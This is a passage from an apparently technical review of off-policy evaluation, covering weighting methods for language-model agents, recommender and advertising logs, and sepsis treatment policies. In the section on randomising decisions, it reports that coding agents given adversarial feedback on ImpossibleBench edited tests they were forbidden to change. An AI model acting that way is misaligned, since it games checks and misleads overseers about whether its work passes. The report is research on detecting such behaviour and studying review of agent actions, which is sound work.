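ADWM never beats this rule, which averages 0.95. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar effect in fitted Q evaluation and corrected for it. The standard version scored about 0.9 everywhere only because its estimate falls as randomness rises. ADWM scored 0.81 in the pooled comparison of ten versions of HotpotQA agents, which is a better test but involves only two underlying agents.

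ADWM's absolute estimates are unusable for judging risk. It estimated the performance of a completely random agent on the household chores at 0.778, although the agent never succeeded. One likely reason is that the detailed algorithm appears to score each simulated run by its closest resemblance to recorded successes, which does not give a success rate. The main text instead defines the estimate as a sum of predicted rewards.

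The weighted baselines were unlikely to do well in this test because Liu and colleagues collected their logs at temperature 0, so overlap failed, and then used token probabilities to approximate β's behaviour. The resulting weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate reached about $6\times10^{20}$ for a score that cannot exceed 1.

The software that converted the model's text into commands made the probabilities even less exact. In one household run, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." while it was already standing there. The software found no match among the 29 permitted commands and executed "go to cabinet 1" instead. The true probability of that action is the total probability of every text that the software would convert into it, and nobody can list all those texts. The experiment therefore shows that weights fail on logs of this kind, which are common,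 but it provides little evidence about logs from an agent that samples its actions and saves their probabilities.

### Randomising a smaller decision

Developers can avoid using text probabilities by randomising a simpler choice around the agent. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, study whether to review an agent's action before it takes effect. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling a customer's order, a coin flip decides whether a reviewer checks it first. The agent's own probabilities do not matter, because the agent is treated as part of the environment. β chooses only between "review" and "do not review", each with probability exactly one half.

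The horizon still matters, because a run counts towards a given reviewing policy only if the coin flips match that policy at every tool call, and few long runs do. Sawarni and colleagues give two ways around this, one of which is to estimate how much a review at one point changes the final outcome if later reviews stay random. Only one coin flip then needs a weight, which is 2 however long the run is. They combine this with a model's predictions, as in a doubly robust estimate.

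The other method keeps the original question but assumes a formula for how much each review adds to the final outcome. It fits the formula so that, after subtracting the estimated effects, the outcome no longer depends on the coin flips. This gives the gain from a whole reviewing policy without trajectory weights, but the estimate is only as accurate as the formula.

On τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service task, reviews raised the estimated success rate for several kinds of order handling. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the effect varied with the agent and the skill. The design was also used to look for dangerous behavior on ImpossibleBench, where some coding tasks have contradictory tests. There, the coin flip decided whether an agent received neutral or adversarial feedback after a failed attempt. Adversarial feedback made agents more likely to edit tests they were forbidden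 to change, particularly when they were close to finishing.

In ordinary usage logs, people choose which model to use instead of being assigned one at random. They may send their hardest tasks to the model they trust most, which is the hidden-cause problem described earlier. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) combines such logs with randomised data and concludes that choosing between families of models for deployment would still require a live randomised trial.

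## Commercial logs with recorded action probabilities

Recommendation, advertising and payment systems avoid most of the difficulties that language-model agents create for importance weighting. A website picks one story or advertisement, and the visitor clicks or doesn't, so the weight usually contains a single ratio. A program makes the choice, often with some deliberate randomness, and can save the probability it used. The company can also run an *A/B test* later, which assigns users at random to the old or the new system and measures the new system's performance on real users, apart from sampling noise.

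The companies' own staff produced all the comparisons with live tests in this section, mostly using data that outsiders cannot see. They knew their systems well, but they had reasons to publish successes.

### News stories at Yahoo

In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues at Yahoo! Labs evaluated rules for choosing the featured story on Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, the site showed one group of visitors stories picked uniformly at random from a pool of about 20, which produced about 40 million records. To evaluate a new rule, they kept only the records where the rule would have picked the story the visitor saw, about two million in all, and calculated the click rate among them. This method, which they call "replay", is the same as the weighted estimator, since a matching record has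 a weight of about 20 and any other record a weight of 0.

In the live comparison, another group of visitors always saw the story with the highest estimated click rate at that moment. After one adjustment, the replayed click rate was very close to the live one on each of the ten days, and also for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views. Returning visitors in the live group often saw the same story again and were probably less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group usually saw something new. A one-step weight does not correct for the effect of earlier views on later clicks, so Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of the same story as one.

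They also tested three algorithms that keep learning from clicks. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced a story onto the page, and the log did not record when, so the replayed and live click rates differed by a factor that changed from day to day. Replay can still compare two algorithms correctly if the factor is the same for both. Plotting the factor for one simple algorithm against the factor for another over 16 days gave a line with a slope of 1.019, where 1 would be perfect. Over 18 days in 2010, with a personalised algorithm in place of one of them, the slope was 1.113. If that line passes near the origin, replay could rank two such algorithms wrongly when their true click rates differ by less than about 11%.

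Li and colleagues do not report how often replay identified the correct winner or how often an interval contained the live result. Yahoo used the random log as a benchmark for comparing new algorithms on that part of the page.

### Advertising at Criteo

Criteo, an online advertising company, has a harder problem because each banner shows a ranked list of products. There are about 860 billion ways to choose and order six products out of 100, so even a single decision can have an enormous weight. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues at Criteo examined the weights from one live test. To detect a 1% change in performance, they had to cap the weights below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but they could guarantee a small enough bias only with a cap above $10^{23}$.

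One study compared four estimators on 39 past A/B tests, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations, with clicks as the reward. All four estimators cap the importance weights at 100. The study left out uncapped estimators because they were too noisy to ever lead to a decision.

The plain clipped estimator did worst. It estimates the gain as the clipped value of the new system minus the ordinary average for the old one. Clipping removes clicks only from the new system's value, so it biases the comparison against any change. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights corrects this bias if the clipped records have the same click rate as the rest, but they often don't.

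Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which 10% of customers are registered and worth 10 each under the old system, and the rest are worth 1. A new system raises the registered customers' value to 12, so the true mean rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If clipping removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the others, the normalised estimate is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.7\times12+0.9\times1}{0.1\times0.7+0.9}\approx1.8$$

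and the better system appears to be worse. Normalising separately for each kind of customer gives the correct 2.1. The two remaining estimators do this, one for groups of displays with similar predicted click rates and the other for each display individually.

| Estimator, weights clipped at 100 | Correlation with live gain | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
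|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Clipped and normalised | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Normalised within groups | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Normalised for each display | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Even with the best estimator, 44% of the predicted improvements turned out neutral or worse in the live test. Gilotte and colleagues care more about missed improvements, shown in the last column, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary A/B test, while a missed improvement never reaches a live test. They plot 90% intervals for the tests but do not count how many contained the live result. The correlations are uncertain by about ±0.13 for the best estimator and ±0.35 for the worst.

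### Payments at Adyen and homepages at Netflix

Adyen processes card payments, and its recommender system adjusts payment requests to make banks more likely to approve them. Adyen reports that 58% of its A/B tests were flat or inconclusive. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025), written solely by an Adyen employee, compares four estimators with a year of live tests. Adyen's system normally takes the action with the highest predicted success and occasionally explores at random. The recorded probabilities come from this exploration traffic, so the logged choices differ a lot from those the evaluated policies would make.

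The full-trajectory and weighted estimators both had a correlation above 0.8 with the live results every week. The direct method's correlation was negative, and the doubly robust estimator's was near zero. The variance of the weighted estimates mostly disappeared after about a million transactions.

Egg blames a poor reward model for the last two results. That would explain the direct method's result but not fully the doubly robust one. A bad model normally adds only noise to a doubly robust estimate, and noise should not have been a large problem at this scale. Fitting the model on the same transactions or an implementation error could have contributed. Egg also writes that the direct method has "around 80% accuracy" in A/B tests but doesn't define accuracy, and the figure is hard to reconcile with a negative correlation.

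The correlation of 0.8 at Adyen is not comparable with the 0.49 at Criteo, because Criteo's figure is for the gain over the old system, while Adyen's appears to be for the level of performance. Levels can correlate well just because some weeks or groups of payments have higher approval rates than others, whatever the policy. Egg gives no figures for how often the weighted estimators had the right sign or how often an interval contained the true value. Adyen uses these estimators to choose which variants go on to an A/B test. The projected benefit of finding good variants sooner is 9 to 54 million extra transactions over six months.

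The most recent comparison comes from Netflix, where editors called curators put together the rows of titles on the homepage. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a study by Netflix staff, estimates how much engagement would fall if a row disappeared, using a part of the system that selects rows partly at random and logs the probabilities. The estimator divides by the sum of the weights, raises any probability below 0.0001 to that value, and requires at least 100 observations per row.

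Across 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured loss ($R^2 = 0.82$). Removing one row changes the system only slightly, so its effect is easier to estimate than that of a new ranking algorithm. Guo and colleagues tried several estimators before settling on this one. If they chose it using the same 11 tests, the $R^2$ somewhat overstates its accuracy. They too do not report how many estimates had the correct sign or how many intervals contained the measured loss. Curators can use the estimates to learn which kinds of row work without running a test for each.

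The Yahoo and Criteo teams both based their estimates on logs from the same days as the live test, so the environment had no time to change. A company would not have this advantage before a launch. Criteo's 39 systems had all been good enough to reach a live test, and a filter might do better on a wider range of candidates, because bad ones are easier to recognise.

### When the probabilities are missing

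Many commercial systems do not have usable action probabilities. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) explains that an advertisement reaches a user through several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules. No single program computes the probability of showing it, and the rules that produce the log change over time. A direct method does not need these probabilities, but it can be inaccurate for advertisements that the old system rarely showed.

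Their solution uses importance weights to train the reward model, so that it is most accurate for the choices that the candidate systems would make. They work out which advertisement each candidate would have chosen for each logged user, and train a classifier to tell which system a given user-advertisement pair came from. Dividing the classifier's probability for the candidate by its probability for the live system gives the estimated weight, so a pair with a 60% chance of coming from the candidate and 20% from the live system has a weight of 3. They average the weights over the candidates and clip them before training the reward model. On Meta's production traffic, this improved the selection of the best candidate, and adding a doubly robust correction gave the highest accuracy.

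Malmir and colleagues also use the classifier to calculate the share of a candidate's choices that the live system would hardly ever have made. Errors on those choices do not shrink with more data, so a candidate with a large share should go to an A/B test instead of being evaluated from the log.

In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), most of them Airbnb staff, considered weighted search logs too noisy and the probability of showing a listing too complicated to obtain. Bookings are also rare, since customers typically travel about twice a year. Airbnb instead added a quick live stage before its A/B tests. One version, *interleaving*, mixes the results of two ranking algorithms into one list and checks which algorithm's listings lead to bookings. It needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B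 test for the same statistical power. An online counterfactual method needed as little as a hundredth on some metrics.

### Using weights inside a live test

Importance weights can also make an A/B test more precise. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, treats the whole test as a single behaviour policy. If a share $p$ of users get policy π and the rest get π′, the probability of action $a$ in the combined log is $p\,\pi(a)+(1-p)\,\pi'(a)$, and each outcome gets the weight

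$$\frac{\pi(a)-\pi'(a)}{p\,\pi(a)+(1-p)\,\pi'(a)}$$

An action that both policies are equally likely to take gets a weight of zero, because its outcome contains no information about which policy is better. Jeunen subtracts a constant from the outcomes to reduce the noise further and proves that the variance is never higher than when comparing two averages in the usual way.

In the two-action example, suppose half the users get the target policy π and half get the behaviour policy β. Action A gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and action B gets −0.4/0.3 = −1.33. The true difference in means is 2. With n users, the variance is 42.2/n for the usual comparison and 2.06/n for the weighted one, so the weighted comparison needs about a twentieth as many users for the same precision. The gain is this large because both policies choose at random between the same two actions. Jeunen tested the method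 only in simulations. It also requires the probability of each recorded action under both policies, which Meta and Airbnb would find hard to supply.

### The probability of a displayed set

A recommender often shows several items at once, called a *slate*. Many systems build a slate by picking one item at a time and log the probability of each pick. If users respond to the set of items and not to the order in which the system picked them, the correct weight is the ratio of the set's probabilities under the target and logging policies. However, the log only contains the probability of picking the items in the order the system used.

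Suppose the logging policy β picks its first item with probabilities 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and then picks again from the remaining two in the same proportions. It shows the set {A, B} with probability 0.51, which is 0.30 from picking A first plus 0.21 from picking B first. A target policy that swaps the probabilities of A and B also shows {A, B} with probability 0.51, so the correct weight is 1. Weights computed from the recorded order would be 0.71 for A then B and 1.4 for B then A. These average to 1 but add noise unrelated to the users.

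The difficulty is that a set of $K$ items has $K!$ orders. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate the total without listing them. They start from the empty set and work up through larger subsets of the slate. The probability $F(S)$ that the program has picked exactly the items in $S$ is a sum over which item came last:

$$F(S)=\sum_{a\in S}F(S\setminus\{a\})\;\mu(a\mid S\setminus\{a\})$$

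where μ is the policy's probability of picking $a$ next. A slate of ten items has 1,024 subsets but about 3.6 million orders. They prove that merging the orders cannot increase the variance when the reward depends only on the set. This is the same reason why weighting sets of language-model answers worked better than weighting ranked lists.

The method requires that each pick depend on which items the program has already chosen, but not on their order. A language model that reads its previous picks in sequence violates this condition unless its operator always presents them in a fixed order. The reward must not depend on position either, so the method does not apply to Criteo's banners, where some slots get more clicks than others. Xie and colleagues tested the calculation on KuaiRec, a dataset of video recommendations, not in a live system. The method gives the correct weight for a slate,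 but that weight can still be very large if the two policies prefer different sets.

### Chess puzzles and long sequences

Recorded probabilities are not enough when the decisions form a long sequence. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose practice puzzles for players on Chess.com. The site supplied a year of data covering 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million users. Its existing rule picks uniformly at random among puzzles rated within 200 points of the player, and moves to easier ones after wrong answers, so the action probabilities are known. The reward is the share of correct moves, scaled up for puzzles rated above the player and down for those rated below.

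Each sequence had 256 puzzles, and the paper considers a product of that many ratios impractical. It instead weights each reward by the ratio for that puzzle alone, leaving out the earlier ratios, over 32 steps. It also clips each ratio to between 0.1 and 10. The paper acknowledges that the result is biased.

Without the earlier weights, the estimate describes a player whose past puzzles all came from Chess.com's rule and whose next puzzle comes from the new policy. It therefore leaves out how the new policy's earlier puzzles would affect the player's later performance, and that effect is the main reason to choose practice puzzles carefully. Ignoring earlier choices also caused the overestimate in the drug-resistant infection example. For chess, the bias could be in either direction, since good practice may help later and hard puzzles may discourage players.

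Clipping adds a smaller bias. If 10,000 puzzles are in range and the new policy gives one of them a probability of 1%, the true ratio is 100 and the clipped ratio is 10, so the puzzle gets a tenth of its proper weight. A puzzle that the new policy would never pick still gets a weight of 0.1. Because rewards are never negative, the upper limit can only lower the estimate, and the lower limit can raise it by at most a tenth of the old rule's return.

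| Player's puzzle rating | Return under Chess.com's rule | Estimated return under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Above 1500 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

The first row's estimate of 57.4 looks too high. A fully solved puzzle rated 200 points above the player earns $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49. If the return is the sum over 32 steps, it cannot exceed 47.7, even for a beginner who solves every puzzle at the top of the range. The limit on small ratios could raise the estimate to about 52.5, still below 57.4. Either Nie and colleagues define the return differently, or the weights average well above 1. The confidence interval of ±1.5 does not resolve the discrepancy, because it measures sampling noise and not bias.

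They did not run a live trial, which they say would need many players and a long time. As a second check, language models calibrated on the ratings of eight strong players judged the new policy's puzzles slightly more fun and slightly harder. The authors call this evidence preliminary.

### Means and tails

None of these field studies checked a tail measure against a live result. Yahoo and Criteo compared clicks, Adyen compared payment results and Netflix compared average engagement.

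A single click or payment approval has an outcome of 0 or 1, so the mean determines the whole distribution and every risk measure. If 5% of payments fail, CVaR at 10% is 0.5, and if more than 10% fail, it is 0. A tail measure adds information only when the outcome can take more than two values, as with the revenue from one advertisement or a merchant's total approvals over a day. Revenue from one advertisement still needs only a one-step weight. A merchant's daily total depends on many decisions, so estimating its CDF requires the product of all their importance ratios, and the variance again grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

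The companies already have the data to check one-step risk estimates. An A/B test records every outcome under the new system, so an analyst could compare the weighted CDF from the old system's log with the CDF observed in the live group. Li and colleagues prove that replay reproduces the probability of every possible history of visits and clicks, which covers the spread of results as well as their mean, but they compared only click rates with live data.

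Bourigault and Bourigault came closest to a live check of tail risk when they tested their certified language-model router on fresh requests, but those requests were benchmark problems, not customers' questions.

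## Hospital records, where action probabilities must be estimated

Doctors do not record how likely they were to choose each possible dose, so hospital records contain states and actions but not the behaviour policy β. The evaluator has to fit a model of β, usually from how often doctors gave each treatment to patients with similar charts. Anything the doctors noticed but did not record, such as how ill a patient looked, can influence both the treatment and the outcome, which is the hidden-cause problem described earlier. Yahoo and Criteo could compare their estimates with live tests, but hospitals rarely run the new policy afterwards, so the size of the error usually remains unknown.

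Much of the debate concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, and the doses of both vary widely from doctor to doctor.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors every four hours. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital, with 48 variables per patient over up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm grouped the measurements into 750 states, and five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 actions. The return was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.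 They estimated the transition probabilities from 80% of the admissions and computed the policy with the highest expected return.

They evaluated it on the other 20% with the weighted estimator and bootstrap bounds. To avoid giving a weight of zero to every patient whose doctor disagreed with the policy even once, they let the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and any other action the remaining 1%. If the 24 other actions share that 1% equally, a single disagreement divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, before the correction for β, so patients whose doctors agreed throughout still dominate the estimate.

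They repeated the process with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest lower bound. The final test used 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, with death in hospital as the outcome. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

Such a large gain is suspicious. On this reward scale, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, or about 1% if they stayed for the average of 14 steps, compared with an actual hospital mortality of 16.4%. Testing on a second database guards against the winner's curse, but not against an error that affects both databases, such as doctors everywhere giving less treatment to healthier patients.

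### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

A few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had examined this kind of evaluation on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database. Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team were co-authors. The researchers evaluated their own policy, not the AI Clinician, but it used the same number of states and the same kinds of action.

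Each test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients, because the doctor and the policy can disagree at every step. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action gave a non-zero weight to only 167 patients. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of non-zero weights, and it is smaller if those weights are unequal. With 25 equally weighted patients and a mortality of 20%, the standard error of the estimated mortality would be 8 percentage points.

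The choice of estimator also changed which policy looked best:

- The per-decision and doubly robust estimators, without normalised weights, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.
- The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70. With their discount factor of 0.95 and average stays of 13 steps, a value of about 50 would already mean that nobody died.
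- The weighted doubly robust estimator placed the learned policy above the doctors, whose value was about 30. But it uses the same over-optimistic model.
- The weighted per-decision estimator uses no model. Under it the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and a policy of never treating anyone looked best.

Komorowski and colleagues had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between given and recommended doses, and found the same pattern for their own policy, for one that chose treatments at random, and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small on the scale of the plot, so mortality appears lowest near zero difference for nearly any policy.

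Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that evaluating a policy from records is most reliable when the policy refines existing practice, because a policy close to the doctors' own matches the treatment that more patients received.

### Why giving no drugs looked better than treatment

In the AI Clinician study, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this result showed a fault in the method.

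For example, suppose 80% of patients are mild cases who receive no drugs, and 95% of them survive. The other 20% are severe cases who always receive drugs. Of these, 60% survive, but all would die untreated. The survival rate is 88% under the doctors' treatment and would be 76% under the no-drug policy. The weighted estimator uses only the mild cases and gives 95% for that policy. The full-trajectory estimator, scoring survival as 1 and death as 0, gives the correct 76%, because it counts the severe cases as deaths.

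Jeter and colleagues claimed that a policy can avoid being judged on hard cases by acting differently from the doctors in them. That is wrong if there is overlap and enough data. If one severe patient in ten received the policy's choice, that patient would count ten times, and severe cases would keep their share of the total. But with about 14 decisions per patient and a few thousand patients, the log may contain no severe patient whose treatment matches the policy's choice at every step, and then the claim is right. The weights show that there is too little data, and a learned model would have to guess the missing outcomes.

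Jeter and colleagues also reran the method on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, 40% of whom died. The best AI policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%. In one patient's chart, it recommended no treatment during hours when blood pressure was below the usual target. They did not report how many patients accounted for the importance weight in this rerun.

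Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that the rerun used a different model and different patients, and that one chart proves nothing. They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy rests on the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI policy does not share this problem because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors do and so is further from the no-drug policy. The higher dosing shows that the AI did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but not that the few patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. The 25 such patients in the 2018 analysis had unusually short stays.

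Two other parts of the reply are also weaker than they look. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, but a patient's doctors have to choose it at every step. Even if they did so half the time, the chance of a match over 14 steps would be about 1 in 16,000, so a test set of 3,417 patients would probably contain no match of that length. The team also used its learned model to simulate patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against a real one of 22.5%. A model can predict outcomes well under that policy and still be wrong about a new one, as in the example of the resistant infection.

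Komorowski and colleagues said that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and needed prospective testing.

### Errors in the fitted probabilities

The AI Clinician paper also measured how much the result depended on the fitted β. It kept the AI policy fixed and recomputed the policy's value with 500 versions of β, each from a different clustering of the training data. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for 66.4% of these versions. In the other third, grouping the same patients differently removed that separation.

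The recommendations also depend on how patients are grouped. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) divided patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

Errors in β also multiply along a trajectory. Normalising the weights removes an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that varies between kinds of patient.

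Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, try to correct this second kind of error. They divide each record's weight by the average weight of similar records, instead of the average over the whole log:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{w_i\,r_i}{\bar w(s_i)},\qquad \bar w(s)=\frac{\sum_j k(s,s_j)\,w_j}{\sum_j k(s,s_j)}$$

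The function $k$ is larger for more similar states. If the model overstates every weight for elderly patients by 50%, for example, their average weight is also 50% too high, and the error cancels.

The tests of the method used one-step problems built from public classification datasets, such as images of handwritten digits. Seven of these had results for both the true β and a deliberately wrong one. Using the wrong β multiplied the average error of the full-trajectory estimator by 4.5 to 23, and that of the weighted estimator by 2.4 to 3.6. With the wrong β, the kernel method had a smaller error than the weighted estimator on six datasets, by at most about a quarter, and about the same error on the seventh.

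If the method compares each record only with nearly identical ones, every weight cancels and the estimate becomes the plain average under β, so it can look accurate just because π and β perform similarly. The tests also had one decision per record, while a patient with sepsis has a dozen or more, so the results may not carry over.

### Bounds when a cause is missing from the chart

A better model of β cannot correct for a cause that the chart omits, but sensitivity analysis, introduced earlier, can give a range. One common version sets its limit, Γ, on how far the hidden cause can change the odds of an action. If the fitted probability is $\hat\beta$ and the true one, given the hidden information $u$, is $\beta(a\mid s,u)$, then

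$$1+\frac1\Gamma\Big(\frac1{\hat\beta}-1\Big)\;\le\;\frac1{\beta(a\mid s,u)}\;\le\;1+\Gamma\Big(\frac1{\hat\beta}-1\Big)$$

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden cause. For each value of Γ, the evaluator finds the highest and lowest estimates that the permitted weights give.

In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, the old rule gave A to 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, and the evaluator saw only an overall rate of 50%. The true chance of a zero return under π was 9%.

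| Limit Γ | Possible weights for a record of A | Estimated chance of a zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.35 to 2.7 | 2.7% to 5.4% |
| 4 | 1.125 to 4.5 | 2.3% to 9.0% |

The true odds are 4 for mild cases and 1/4 for severe ones, against fitted odds of 1, so Γ = 4 is the smallest correct limit. The true chance of failure is at the top of the range that Γ = 4 gives, because every failure was a severe case. Assuming Γ = 2 would give a narrower range that excludes the true chance. The analysis is still useful because it shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the decision.

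These ranges widen quickly as the number of decisions grows. With Γ = 2 and fitted probabilities of one half, the true weight of a ten-step trajectory can be anywhere from 0.06 to 58 times the calculated one. Namkoong and colleagues showed in 2020 that even a little confounding at every step can heavily bias an estimate. They therefore computed bounds that assume the hidden cause affects only one decision, which keeps the ranges narrow enough to use. This assumption may suit an initial decision in an emergency room better than two weeks of intensive care. Kallus and Zhou, also in 2020, derived bounds for trajectories that never end by searching over state weights instead of products of ratios. In both approaches, sampling error adds to the range, and it is already large with 25 patients.

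### Asking experts about treatments nobody gave

Clinicians could also supply the missing outcomes. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), Tang and Wiens propose asking them what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Adding the answers to the log as extra patients would distort the patient mix, because some kinds of case would get more answers than others. In the paper's example, this raises an estimate from the correct 0.5 to 0.67.

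They instead split each patient's weight among the recorded treatment and the annotated ones. If there is an answer for every alternative, the estimate for one decision is

$$\hat V_i=\pi(a_i)\,r_i+\sum_{a\ne a_i}\pi(a)\,g_{i,a}$$

where $g_{i,a}$ is the expert's estimate for action $a$. For a patient who received A and returned 10, and who the expert thinks would have returned 4 on B, this gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The formula does not use β's probabilities at all. For several steps, Tang and Wiens apply it backwards from the end, as in the doubly robust estimator. No factor exceeds 1, so the weights cannot explode.

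Tests of the method used a sepsis simulator with returns between −1 and 1, and 50 logs of 1,000 patients each. The simulator supplied the "expert" answers.

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation with true values | Share of worse policies judged at least as good as β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision weighting, no answers | 0.113 | 0.60 | 34% |
| Perfect answers | 0.013 | 0.995 | 4.5% |
| Answers that assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 | 22% |
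| The same, corrected with a learned model | 0.028 | 0.98 | 4% |

A perfect answer has to predict a patient's whole future under the new policy, which a clinician can hardly do. The third row is more realistic, because clinicians know what usually happens next under their own care. Random noise in the answers did little harm, but no clinician took part, so the experiment does not measure how accurate real answers would be. Annotating every alternative for 3,855 sepsis patients, with 25 actions and 13 steps, would take about 1.2 million answers. Tang and Wiens suggest filling the gaps with a model of the answers, and using the method only for policies that have already passed every check on past records.

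### The timing of vasopressin

In septic shock, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin. In a larger study of a simpler decision, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides when to add vasopressin, using data from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. According to a 2025 summary of the same title by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, they trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and validated it on 628 others from those hospitals and 10,217 from external datasets.

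The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. In a JournalFeed summary, Jason Lesnick reports that the policy also recommended starting it earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. When a patient's treatment agreed with the policy, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

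That result comes from comparing patients whose care matched the policy with patients whose care did not. The AI Clinician's dose comparison had the same weakness. Here the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but the adjustment cannot cover causes missing from the chart. Overlap between the policy and actual care is also limited. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients and only 31% received it, so at most 44% can have received the recommended care, even ignoring the timing.

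CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents the 19% as a reduction compared with usual care, which this comparison cannot establish. In the same article, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah warns that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. Randomised trials have found a much weaker effect for this class of drug. *ABC’S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to interpreting AI studies, cites a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) and advises caution because the new study's benefit is larger than expected. If 40% of untreated patients died, an odds ratio of 0.81 would be a relative risk of about 0.88, near the favourable end of that interval. The two figures measure different effects, though, since the trials tested whether to give the drug and the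 policy also chose when.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the policy's general direction, but the trial will not test a rule that adapts to each patient.

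### Plans for prospective trials

In October 2018, the AI Clinician team planned to trial its system in British hospitals, according to *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* (2018). HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the vasopressin team also intends to use its model in clinical settings. Neither team's published evaluation includes patients whom doctors treated on the policy's advice.

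Such a trial would also test something different from π, because doctors can accept or reject each recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how such advice affects doctors' decisions. Gottesman and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a system should offer several acceptable treatments and let the doctor choose. More of the recorded treatments would match such a policy.
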